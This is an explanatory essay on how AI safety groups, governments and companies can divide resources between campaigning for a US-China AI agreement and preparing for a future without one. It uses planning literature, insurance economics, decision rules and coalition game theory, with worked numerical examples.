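# Shaping the future or hedging against it: how organizations with partial leverage over AI should choose

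## Shaping, hedging and partial leverage: what the terms mean

Many organizations want to influence how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. Nonprofit safety organizations study the dangers of advanced systems and press for rules, governments write the rules, and AI companies build the systems. None of them alone decides the outcome. Each therefore has to divide its money and staff between bringing about a future it wants and preparing for futures it cannot prevent.

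A safety organization drawing up next year's budget could campaign for an international agreement on AI, most obviously one between the United States and China, or it could prepare institutions such as regulators and emergency planners for a world without one. At the end of 2026 either plan looks defensible, because the two governments' recent steps could be the beginning of a treaty or a substitute for one. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term President Trump dislikes, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026); the Chinese statement calls the same talks an AI dialogue. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay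 in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how that would work. By the middle of that month, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

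### The basic terms

Shaping is effort to make a chosen future more likely. Hedging is effort to improve outcomes in futures the organization does not bring about. The campaign for an agreement is shaping, and the work on institutions is hedging.

Defense planners were using the terms "shaping" and "hedging" as the Cold War ended. Davis (1989), in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, proposed a US strategy with a core part, a part for shaping the environment and a part for hedging. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, built a procedure for the US Army around the same distinction. Planners list the assumptions about the future that a plan depends on and identify those that events could overturn. They then define shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it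 does. In a later book of the same title, Dewar gives the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the repair shop is shaping, while asking a neighbor whether you could borrow theirs is hedging.

The target future is the specific outcome a shaping strategy tries to produce. For the campaigners, it might be an agreement that neither country will widely release its most powerful models before testing them for dangers to international security. The default future is what happens if the strategy fails. Campaigners tend to describe the target in detail and leave the default vague. This is a mistake, because the value of success depends on the default. A treaty adds less if the default is two competent national laws than if it is an unregulated race.

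Partial leverage is the ability to change the probability of an outcome without being able to determine it. Suppose an organization campaigns for an agreement that has a 10 percent chance without the campaign and a 13 percent chance with it. The organization's counterfactual influence, the difference its own action makes, is 3 percentage points. That could be worth a great deal, but the organization still has an 87 percent chance of ending up in the default future. Real organizations fall between complete control, which would make hedging unnecessary, and no influence, where shaping would be pointless. They can use formal decision models to work out how much influence makes shaping worthwhile.

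### What each actor can move

Leverage depends on who is acting. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, observes that one actor may be able to change a condition that is fixed for another. For example, the US government can change its export rules on AI chips, but a small nonprofit has to treat them as fixed.

The Army's planners had the same problem at a workshop that Dewar and colleagues describe. When participants imagined a future in which America's long-range weapons no longer worked against its opponents, they easily named shaping actions, above all research to keep the weapons effective. They struggled to name shaping actions for a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, because the Army directly controlled so little of what would bring that future about.

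Safety organizations can use argument, research and campaigning, but they cannot bind anyone. They can change what people in authority believe, and they can have usable proposals ready when those people want one. One example of such research is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments and is meant to support dialogue between them.

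AI companies have leverage through their models, their money and their example. They decide what to train and when to release it, they pay for research and lobbying, and a safeguard that one leading company uses is hard for its rivals to dismiss as impractical. This leverage can also work against safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists companies that fell short of their own safety commitments. It also cites reporting that technology lobbyists turned the US Congress away from strict rules by arguing that such rules would hand America's lead to China.

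Governments can use law, procurement and diplomacy. A law binds companies on a government's own territory, a purchasing rule reaches any company that wants to sell to the state, and only governments can sign treaties. Even the United States cannot legislate for China, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if export controls on chips and very strong security around American models preserved the country's lead, the US government could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. A government's leverage therefore depends partly on how far ahead its companies are, and that can change within months.

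### Hedging is neither waiting nor forecasting

Hedging means doing early the jobs that can't wait until the outcome is clear, though it is easily mistaken for doing nothing. Dewar and colleagues illustrate this with a picnic. Nobody can stop the rain, but before it starts the hosts can clear a space indoors and put the barbecue under the eaves. Carrying in the table can wait, so it isn't part of the hedge.

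Their business case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West and sold cheap gas to Europe, and the company acted on it while prices were still high. It worked to cut the cost of the platform and did not join its competitors in buying other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, Shell bought reserves at half their price six months earlier. The case shows how much activity a hedge can involve, but it is a single example, selected because it went well, so it is little evidence of how often hedging succeeds.

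Shell's planners also needed only to find the opening of the Soviet Union plausible, not to predict it. That matters for AI because forecasters have struggled to predict it. Convergence Analysis reviews the record, including two forecasting tournaments. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus did only narrowly better than chance. In a later one, expert forecasters and specialists debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. A planner can hedge without settling that debate. She supposes that an assumption has failed, works out what the organization would then wish it had done, and decides which of those things are worth doing now.

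Organizations still need forecasts at a later stage, because they cannot prepare for everything. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and not in others. To choose a strategy, an organization therefore has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

### No-regret moves, options and large commitments

Moves also differ in what an organization could lose by making them. *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 paper by the McKinsey consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, sorts business decisions by how they pay off in different scenarios. Its categories apply to AI with little change.

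A no-regret move is an action whose benefits outweigh the money and effort it takes in every future considered. Some good candidates come from two groups of writers who disagree sharply about where AI is going. One group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. The other, which wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expects gradual change like that brought by electricity. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments should build technical expertise. But they do not estimate how much money or effort these steps would take, so their agreement does not establish that the steps are no-regret moves. They also disagree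 mainly about the pace and effects of AI, and do not test the steps against futures with and without an international agreement.

An option is a limited investment now that makes a larger action possible later without committing anyone to it. In AI, it could be a small computing facility that the United States and China guard jointly. Inspectors there would re-run a sample of a developer's work to check that the developer described it honestly. Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters as an open task. The two governments could try one, then expand or drop it.

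Options have drawbacks too. When Federal Express started overnight delivery, it could have limited its risk by leasing ordinary cargo planes, but Courtney and colleagues explain that larger planes would have brought it under restrictive aviation rules. The company bought its own small jets, nearly went bankrupt, and then changed the industry. Courtney and colleagues also warn that a series of small investments may secure only a losing position.

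A large commitment brings large gains in some futures and large losses in others. For example, a country might stop developing its most powerful models before its rivals have agreed to do the same. Everyone is safer if the rivals follow, but if they don't, the country may face the same dangers from foreign systems while having weakened its own AI industry. Baker and colleagues raise this second possibility to explain why states want proof of each other's compliance.

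Shaping usually takes large commitments and hedging often takes the form of options, but these pairings aren't fixed. In the 1990s Microsoft bet on a closed commercial network. It also watched subscriber numbers and kept engineers with general skills, and it rebuilt the service around the open internet once it was clear that the internet would win. Courtney and colleagues recommend combining a bet on one future with some means of changing course.

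### Actions that do both jobs

Some work makes the target future more likely and is also useful if that future comes late or never. The best example in AI policy is verification, which is how one country checks that another is keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use outside equipment, which either taps the data passing between chips or records things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research is much further along.

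Verification can shape the future by building trust. Governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether a rival is limiting its AI too. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before.

It works as a hedge because serious talks might begin suddenly, after a terrorist attack that used AI or a near miss. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 pushed even rival states to cooperate fairly quickly. Negotiators could then use only methods that already exist, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first. One of the faster ones is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in under two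 years and then fit it to existing chips. If no treaty ever comes, a national regulator could use many of the same tools on companies at home.

Verification does both jobs, but that does not make it a no-regret move. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want to cooperate. If governments lack the will to agree, better sensors will do little to bring a treaty closer. Baker and colleagues add that verification without proper limits could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Much of the technology also has yet to be built. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues described mechanisms of varying maturity that still needed research and testing.

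### What the evidence has to settle

An organization can justify its choices with a theory of change, an account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. For example, its briefings might persuade legislators, who then press diplomats to put AI on the agenda. Writing the account down makes it easier to see which steps the organization has evidence for and which it merely hopes will happen.

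A theory of victory is a stable end state in which AI risk is very low, together with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Convergence Analysis discusses an international moratorium on advanced AI as one candidate. An organization can have a convincing theory of change for passing one bill without having a theory of victory.

Whether to shape or to hedge then depends on facts beyond the definitions, including how much influence the organization has. That influence is hard to measure. If a treaty follows a campaign, the campaign may have caused it, hastened it slightly or made no difference, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

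Whether others will join also matters. A treaty needs at least two governments, and a company that holds back a model does little for the world's safety if a competitor releases a similar one the next month. An organization's choice can depend almost entirely on what it expects the others to do.

Shaping and hedging may also conflict. They compete for the same staff and money, and sometimes a hedge directly damages the shaping effort. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal. The right way to prevent an attack is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away gives you a head start if the animal charges, but it may also provoke the charge. Similarly, a government that loudly prepares for an AI race in case talks fail could provoke the other side into racing. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners sometimes keep a hedge secret, or delay it until there are clear signs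 that shaping is failing.

The same planners offer a simple test of whether an action can wait. It can if there will be enough warning to carry it out before the assumption fails or, if there will be no warning, if the organization could still act quickly enough afterwards. Otherwise, planners should consider the action now. A statement for the day that talks collapse can easily wait, but a monitoring device that takes two years to develop can't if the crisis that opens negotiations arrives with a month's notice. Acting early can also be a mistake. Dewar and colleagues imagine a United States that wanted to help break up the Soviet Union by opening diplomatic relations with Latvia. They note that doing so before the Berlin Wall fell might have been counterproductive.

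## Decision models: how much influence makes shaping worthwhile

Whether to fund a campaign that raises the chance of a treaty by 3 percentage points depends on what else the money could buy. Economists have studied a closely related problem since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Their model of how people deal with risk needs only small changes to apply to organizations with partial leverage over AI.

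### Lowering the odds of a loss, or its size

Ehrlich and Becker considered someone who might suffer a loss and can prepare for it in two ways. Self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, give everyday examples. Stronger locks make a burglary less likely. A sprinkler system reduces the damage from a fire but doesn't prevent it. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and soften others.

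In the standard version of the model, the person pays for her precautions whether or not the loss occurs, and each further dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. She keeps spending until another dollar would no longer raise her average satisfaction across the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

For an organization trying to influence AI, the loss is the gap between the target future and the default future. Shaping is a kind of self-protection because it makes that loss less likely, and hedging is a kind of self-insurance because it makes the loss smaller. The analogy is imperfect because a homeowner expects not to have a fire, while a campaigner for a US-China agreement may think failure is 90 percent likely. The homeowner can also keep her money, whereas an organization with a fixed budget mostly has to decide how to divide it between shaping and hedging.

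### The rule for the next dollar

Let T be the value of the target future, D the value of the default future and p the probability of reaching the target. Shaping effort, s, raises p. Hedging effort, h, raises D. The expected value of the organization's plan is

p(s)T + (1 − p(s))D(h)

Suppose the organization has one more unit of effort to spend. If it spends the unit on shaping, the probability of success rises by p'(s), the slope of p at that point. Every bit of added probability replaces a future worth D(h) with one worth T, so the gain is p'(s)(T − D(h)). If it spends the unit on hedging, the default future improves by D'(h). That improvement matters only if the default future happens, which has probability 1 − p(s), so the gain is (1 − p(s))D'(h). The next unit should therefore go to shaping when

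p'(s)(T − D(h)) > (1 − p(s))D'(h)

and to hedging when the right-hand side is larger.

An example with invented numbers shows how much influence shaping can require. Suppose the target future is worth 100, the default future is worth 20, and the chance of reaching the target is 10 percent, so the expected value is 28. The organization's budget can either raise that chance by 1 percentage point or add 2 units of value to the default future. Shaping raises the expected value by 0.8, to 28.8. Hedging raises it by 1.8, to 29.8, because the default future is 90 percent likely. Since each percentage point is worth 0.8, the same budget would have to buy 2.25 points to match the hedge. A campaign that raised the chance from 10 to 13 percent would gain 2.4 and so be the better choice.

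The 2.25 points apply only to these numbers and depend heavily on the value assigned to the default future. Someone who thinks AI will spread as gradually as electricity did might put the default at 80. The gap is then only 20, and shaping has to add 9 points to match the same hedge. Someone who expects disaster without a treaty, and thinks no preparation would help, puts the value of hedging at zero and should shape if they have any influence at all. Two organizations that agree on how much influence they have can therefore both be right, given their own beliefs, to spend their money differently.

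### Why a good hedge weakens the case for shaping

Hedging makes shaping less valuable because it raises D, and the gain from shaping depends on T − D. If earlier hedging has lifted the default future from 20 to 60, each percentage point of probability is worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, and shaping has to raise the probability by 4.5 points to match hedging. Shaping also makes hedging less valuable. Once a treaty is 60 percent likely, the organization will probably never use its hedge, and one percentage point of shaping is worth as much as 2 units of hedging.

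Insurers know the first of these effects well. Courbage and colleagues explain that insurance discourages people from preventing a loss because it narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes. But if the insurer charges careful customers less, insurance also encourages prevention, since prevention lowers the premium.

Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the same reasoning to governments. They imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes. The islanders also store food for flood years, and dikes reduce the amount they must set aside each dry year because there are more dry years between floods. To have 100 pounds ready for a flood, they must set aside 100 pounds every dry year without dikes, 20 pounds with 6-foot dikes and 10 pounds with 15-foot dikes.

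Now suppose one agency builds the dikes, another stores the food, and they don't coordinate. In the simplest version of the model, the stockpile fully makes up for flood losses. The dike builders see no difference between flood years and dry years, so they stop building, overlooking the money that dikes save on food. A government that counted this saving would keep building until the last dollar spent on dikes reduced the average flood loss by a dollar. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to focus too much on insurance and too little on making disasters less likely.

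This result is theoretical, and its extreme form is unlikely in AI, where hardly anyone expects preparation to make a world without an agreement as good as one with it. But a milder version could easily happen inside a safety organization. If its preparedness team does well, its diplomacy team will look less useful, and the organization may overlook that even a temporary agreement might give the preparedness team several more years to work.

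Because each activity reduces the value of the other, splitting a budget can also be worse than specializing. Suppose the organization has ten budgets like the one in the example, each buying either 2.5 points of probability or 2 units of default value, with no diminishing returns. Spending everything on shaping gives an expected value of 48, and spending everything on hedging gives 46. An even split gives only 45.75. A mixture is best only if returns diminish quickly enough, so that the first campaign or emergency plan achieves far more than the tenth. Returns to shaping may even increase at first, since half a campaign can achieve nothing. In that case, the organization should compare whole plans, because if it considered only the next dollar, it would never start shaping.

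The simple model also assumes that hedging doesn't change p and that a failed campaign doesn't change D, but either assumption could be wrong. In the example, a hedge that provokes the other side would lose its entire benefit if it lowered the chance of a treaty by about 2.3 percentage points. A failed campaign can still leave something useful, such as a working hotline or a group of officials who know each other. If the campaign that raises the chance of a treaty by 1 percentage point also improves the default future by 1 unit, its gain rises from 0.8 to about 1.7, close to the gain from the pure hedge. Research on verifying an agreement should be assessed this way too, with separate estimates of its effects on p and D.

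### Caution and unreliable tools

So far the organization has cared only about the average result. Many people would accept a lower average to make bad outcomes less bad, which economists call risk aversion. Courbage and colleagues report that in the basic two-outcome model, greater risk aversion always leads people to buy more self-insurance but not always more self-protection. Self-protection, such as locks, leaves the owner poorer in every case, including the worst one, in which burglars get in anyway. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that, for one mathematical form of risk aversion, more cautious people spend more on self-protection when the probability of loss is below 50 percent and less when it is above. Many AI campaigns face a loss that is more than 50 percent likely, so in this model a more cautious organization would spend less on them.

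When the budget is fixed and the only choice is between shaping and hedging, caution always raises the amount of influence needed to make shaping worthwhile, because a cautious organization gives extra weight to improvements in the worse future. For instance, if it values each future at the square root of its score, the threshold in the example rises from 2.25 points to about 3.6. This adjustment makes sense only if the scores measure something like wealth or safety. If the scores of 100 and 20 already express how much the organization cares about each future, the adjustment would count caution twice.

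In *Should We Do More When We Know Less*, Li and Peter (2018) find that uncertainty about a precaution's effectiveness does not change how much a risk-averse person would pay for self-protection, as long as the average reduction in probability stays the same. A campaign that is certain to add 1 percentage point to the chance of a treaty is worth the same as one with a 10 percent chance of adding 10 points, because both leave the organization with the same overall chance.

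Uncertainty does lower what people would pay for self-insurance. Li and Peter give the example of a sprinkler that might not work in a fire. The AI equivalent is a regulator that turns out to have no usable powers after treaty talks have failed. A cautious organization would value a hedge with an even chance of adding 4 units or nothing less than one that reliably adds 2, although with the square-root scores the discount is only about 2 percent. Li and Peter also find that uncertainty can raise or lower the best amount of self-insurance, since some people respond to an unreliable precaution by taking more of it. If a hedge is as uncertain to succeed as a campaign, the uncertainty counts against the hedge, contrary to the common intuition that shaping is the gamble and hedging the safe choice.

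### When nobody knows how much influence the organization has

Suppose the organization in the example does not know how much influence it has. There is a 10 percent chance that its budget buys 10 percentage points of probability and a 90 percent chance that it buys none. The hedge adds 2 units to the default future in either case. The table shows the gains over doing nothing.

| | Gain with 10 points of influence | Gain with no influence | Expected gain | Worst gain | Largest regret |
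|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | 8.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Hedging | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

Hedging has the higher expected gain. It also has the better worst case, so an organization that wants to do as well as possible if things go badly would choose it too.

The last column favors shaping instead. Regret is the difference between what an organization gained and what it could have gained had it known the facts. An organization that shapes and turns out to have no influence regrets the 1.8 it would have gained from hedging. An organization that hedges and turns out to have great influence gains 1.8 when it could have gained 8, so its regret is 6.2. The minimax regret rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is shaping. If the organization can divide its budget and returns are proportional to spending, it would follow the same rule by putting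 about 78 percent into shaping, which lowers the largest regret to about 1.4.

The example shows that the robust choice for an organization that doesn't trust its own forecasts can be either hedging or shaping, on the same facts, depending on what robust means. People often recommend hedging, and an organization should hedge if it is more afraid of getting nothing for its money than of missing a rare chance to change history. If the missed chance worries it more, it should shape. Neither way of choosing relies on probabilities.

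Minimax regret has two serious weaknesses. It ignores probabilities, so an organization using it would still choose shaping if the chance of having any influence were one in a million. Its result can also change when an option is added that nobody ends up choosing. Suppose a third plan gains 9 if the organization has no influence and nothing if it has. The largest regret is now 9 for shaping, 7.2 for hedging and 8 for the new plan. Hedging has the lowest of these, so the organization would switch from shaping to hedging under this rule.

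### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a US research organization, developed a more flexible method called robust decision making, set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to run a candidate strategy through hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions, without first agreeing on which future is most likely. They then look for the conditions under which the strategy does badly compared with the alternatives, revise it and run it again. The aim is to find strategies that do reasonably well across many futures, and these often include plans to change course when particular signs appear.

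A small version can be worked out by hand, with the hedge's gain fixed at 1.8, influence set at 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, and the gap between the two futures set at 20, 50 or 80. Shaping wins in six of the twelve combinations. With 1 point of influence it always loses. With 3 points it wins only if the gap is 80, with 5 points it needs a gap of at least 50, and with 10 points it always wins. Planners who disagree about AI can use these results to see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If they are sure that the organization's influence is around 1 point, they can stop arguing about how bad the default future would be, because no answer would change the decision.

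Shaping wins in six of the twelve cases, but that count depends on which values the analyst chose to include, so it doesn't mean shaping has a 50 percent chance of being right. Adding more rows with low influence would make shaping look worse. The organization still has to judge probabilities, but the method reduces that to judging whether a probability is above a threshold. In the example with uncertain influence, shaping has the higher expected gain only if the chance of having 10 points of influence is above 22.5 percent. An organization may be unable to say whether that chance is 5 percent or 10 percent and still be confident that it is below 22.5 percent.

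### Learning before committing

An organization could also try to find out how much influence it has before it spends the budget. With a perfect test, it would shape in the 10 percent of cases where it has great influence and gain 8, and hedge in the other 90 percent and gain 1.8, for an average of 2.42. Without the test, the best it can do is hedge and gain 1.8. The test is therefore worth up to 0.62 to the organization.

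Any real test of influence is imperfect. Suppose the organization runs a small pilot campaign. If it has great influence, the pilot succeeds 80 percent of the time. If it has none, the pilot still appears to succeed 10 percent of the time, because the officials were going to act anyway. The pilot is worth about 0.33. If such false successes happen 30 percent of the time, its value falls to 0.01. The pilot's usefulness therefore depends on how well the organization can estimate its counterfactual influence.

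Learning also takes time. If the delay reduces the gains from shaping and hedging by the same percentage, waiting for a perfect answer is worthwhile as long as that reduction is less than about 25 percent. With the better of the two pilots, the limit falls to about 16 percent. A short policy window can therefore justify acting on a guess that would be reckless if the organization had five years to check it.

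Economists have studied the value of waiting for information since the 1970s. Courbage and colleagues trace this work to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and to Claude Henry. If one choice is irreversible and better information is expected, a decision maker has a reason to prefer the choice that can still be changed. For example, a forest left standing this year can still be cut next year, but cutting it can't be undone. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

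In AI policy, it is often unclear whether shaping or hedging keeps more choices open. An organization that spends a year preparing for a world without a treaty can still campaign for one afterwards, unless governments have settled into a race by then. If an organization campaigns loudly against AI companies, they may stop inviting it to help write their safety procedures. Option value is a reason to choose whichever course is easier to reverse, and that can be shaping. The same reasoning applies when governments choose between writing rules now and building the ability to write them later. Uncertainty alone does not justify delay, either. Courbage and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

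### Planning for the futures where effort matters most

Because an organization's work matters only in futures it can change, some people conclude that it should plan for the futures in which its work would make the most difference, even if those futures are unlikely. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce future suffering, makes one version of this argument. It argues that the possibility of advanced AI arriving very soon supports technical safety work now, because in that case its arrival would be a surprise, few people would have worked on the problem, and each of them would have more influence. If AI takes longer, the post expects that companies and governments will probably spend large sums on safety. Its author makes this case despite leaning toward longer timelines. However, the extra influence depends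 on surprise, so it shrinks as more people expect rapid progress and prepare for it.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect influence to be concentrated in some futures. Suppose a campaign raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a tenth, whatever they were. A 50 percent chance would rise by 2.4 percentage points, a 10 percent chance by 0.9 points, and a 0.1 percent chance by only 0.01. An organization that can't tell whether its chance is 50 percent or 0.1 percent gets nearly all of its expected influence from the 50 percent case. The constant effect on the odds is a convenient assumption, and real campaigns may not behave that way, but it is plausible that effort changes the chance of success more in close contests than in hopeless ones.

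An organization that plans as if the contest were close can still choose wrongly. With the same values as before, including the gap of 80, and a hedge that adds 2 units to the default future, shaping gains 1.9 and hedging gains 1.0 if the chance of a treaty is 50 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, shaping gains almost nothing and hedging gains 2.0. An organization that considers only the 50 percent case will choose to shape, but one that thinks the two cases equally likely and counts both will choose to hedge, because shaping gains about 0.96 on average and hedging gains 1.5. The argument for high-leverage futures justifies giving them more weight but not ignoring the others, because hedging gains the most where shaping is hopeless.

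The two ways of reasoning agree if nothing the organization does can improve the hopeless case. Hedging is then worth 0.5 on average, and shaping is the better choice. People who say that everyone will die anyway without a particular breakthrough are assuming that no possible hedge would help in that case, which is a strong claim that needs its own evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked this habit of thought in a post on April Fools' Day 2022, which announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He seems to have meant it, since Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing him say basically the same things on other days. Yudkowsky thought humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI, but he still wanted people to work on improving the odds. He proposed measuring their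 success by the logarithm of the odds, so that a doubling would count equally however low the odds started. He objected to people who know their clever scheme will almost certainly fail but act as if it will work because all is lost otherwise. In his view, they have stopped thinking about the real world. Good surprises do happen, but probably not the one a particular scheme requires, and people who have planned around an imaginary situation will be badly placed to use the surprise that does come.

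If a plan works only when a convenient assumption is true, and that assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, the plan's expected value is halved. Five such independent assumptions leave about 3 percent of the value, so a gain of 1.9 from shaping falls to about 0.06. People seldom notice this because they adopt the assumptions one at a time, and each looks reasonable given the ones before. The plan may also do harm if an assumption is false. For example, an organization that stakes its reputation on an imminent treaty loses credibility if there is no treaty, which is the more likely outcome.

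Yudkowsky's own measure counts any doubling of the odds of survival as the same achievement, whether the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 33 to 50 percent. That may help people who need a reason to keep working. An organization deciding between shaping and hedging should use percentage points instead, because the second improvement is worth more than 150 times as much as the first.

Ladish accepts the warning but prefers a framing from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind stops trying to limit her losses, works out which unlikely cards (her "outs") would let her win, and plays so that she can win if she draws one. Ladish admits that people could use this idea to excuse wishful thinking, so he distinguishes between betting on something improbable because it is comforting and working on something that has to succeed if humanity is to avoid extinction. Any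 workable plan probably has several such parts, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one even if the others will probably fail.

The calculation also has to include the other conditions for success. Suppose a treaty requires reliable verification, a willing US government and a willing Chinese government. If each has an independent 50 percent chance, the treaty has a 12.5 percent chance, and research that raises the chance of reliable verification from 50 to 60 percent adds 2.5 points. That is just enough to beat the hedge. If each government has only a 20 percent chance of being willing, the same research adds 0.4 points and hedging is far better. A researcher who assumes that both governments will be willing would then attribute the full 10 points to her work, 25 times the actual gain.

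## Coalitions in game theory, experiments and business

The analysis so far assumes that the organization choosing between shaping and hedging acts alone. But an agreement on AI would need several organizations, companies or governments to act together, so the value of each member's effort would depend on what the others do.

### Ten organizations and one treaty

In the same invented example as before, the target future is worth 100, the default future is worth 20, and the target has a 10 percent chance. Ten equal organizations could campaign for the target together. If all ten join, its chance rises to 50 percent. If even one stays out, the campaign achieves nothing. Each organization could instead spend its budget on a hedge that adds 2 units to the value of the default future.

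A successful campaign gains 32, because each percentage point is worth 0.8, and a single hedge gains 1.8. An organization that takes the other nine organizations' plans as given should therefore join if the chance that all nine will join exceeds 1.8/32, or about 6 percent. A single funder who controlled all ten budgets could gain 18 from ten hedges, and so should try the campaign only if its chance of success exceeds 18/32, or about 56 percent.

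Both calculations are correct. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten because a single member gives up one hedge and the group gives up ten. If the chance of success is 30 percent, each member is right to join once the others have committed, but the group would have done better not to start.

A coalition can easily fall into this trap. Suppose ten organizations promise to campaign, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its promise. All ten will do so only 11 percent of the time, so the campaign gains 3.4 on average. Each member stays because it would get only 1.8 by leaving to hedge, even though the group would gain 18 if all ten hedged. The campaign is better for the group than hedging only if each member is at least 94 percent likely to keep its promise.

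Organizations can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If each expects the others to hedge, its best choice is to hedge too, and the group gets 18 when it could have had 32. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each organization does best by joining if the others join and hedging if they don't. Meeting the 6 percent threshold also requires more trust than it seems to. If the nine others decide independently, each must be about 73 percent likely to join for there to be a 6 percent chance that they all do.

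The organizations could reduce both risks with conditional commitments, which are promises to act if others do the same. If each promises to start campaigning once the other nine have signed, nobody gives up a hedge for a coalition that never forms. But members may still fail to do what they promised, and time-sensitive hedges may lose value while the signatures come in.

They could also plan a campaign that doesn't need everyone. If any eight of the ten are enough and each is 80 percent reliable, the campaign succeeds 68 percent of the time and gains 21.7, which beats hedging. But a member may then be tempted to leave the work to others. If the other nine are each 99 percent reliable, its own contribution will almost never decide the result, and it does more good by hedging.

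Coalitions also make it hard to assign credit. When all ten members are necessary, each can truthfully claim the campaign's entire effect of 40 percentage points as its counterfactual influence. The claims add up to 400 points, so a funder who paid each member for its claimed influence would pay for the same result ten times.

### When members count only their own gains

The 6 percent threshold assumes that each organization cares about the total benefit, no matter who receives it. Some charities may, but governments and companies mostly count what they gain themselves. Suppose the ten members are countries that share the gain of 32 equally, and each hedge protects only the country that pays for it. Each country then compares a gain of 3.2 with a gain of 1.8, so it should join only if there is at least a 56 percent chance that all the others will join. That requires each of the others to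 be about 94 percent likely to join.

Treaties are harder still when every contribution helps a little and no single one is essential. The economist Scott Barrett illustrates this with a game in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. Ten players can each buy up to ten "windmills" for 10 pence apiece, and every windmill pays 5 pence to each player. A buyer therefore loses 5 pence on each windmill, while the group gains 40. If everyone buys ten, each player ends up £4 better off than if nobody buys any. But each player does best by buying none, whatever the others do, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma.

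A government could tax everyone in its country to pay for the windmills, but no authority can tax sovereign states. Nordhaus (2015) traces this difficulty to the principles of the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. A treaty between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In Barrett's game, such a treaty would be small. Suppose members buy windmills only when they come out ahead as a group. With three members, each windmill costs 10 pence and returns 15 to the group, so they buy all 30 they can, and each member gains 50 pence. If one leaves, the other two would only break even, so they stop buying and the one who left loses its 50 pence. With four members, each gains £1, but a member who leaves still benefits from the 30 windmills the other three buy, and gains £1.50. The treaty therefore settles at three members. Members and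 outsiders together gain £12, out of a possible £40.

Negotiators can attract more members by asking for less. Suppose staying out of the treaty costs a country 30 pence in damage to its reputation. If the treaty requires ten windmills, staying out saves the country 50 pence, so it stays out. If the treaty requires only five, staying out saves 25 pence, so all ten countries sign. This shallow treaty gains £20, which is more than the small treaty gains but half of what full cooperation would bring.

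This is why Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that tighter emission limits alone would not have rescued the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. In the windmill game, a trade penalty of more than 50 pence would be enough, but Barrett warns that governments may not believe that others will impose strong trade restrictions, or may not accept such restrictions as legitimate. He prefers to break the problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

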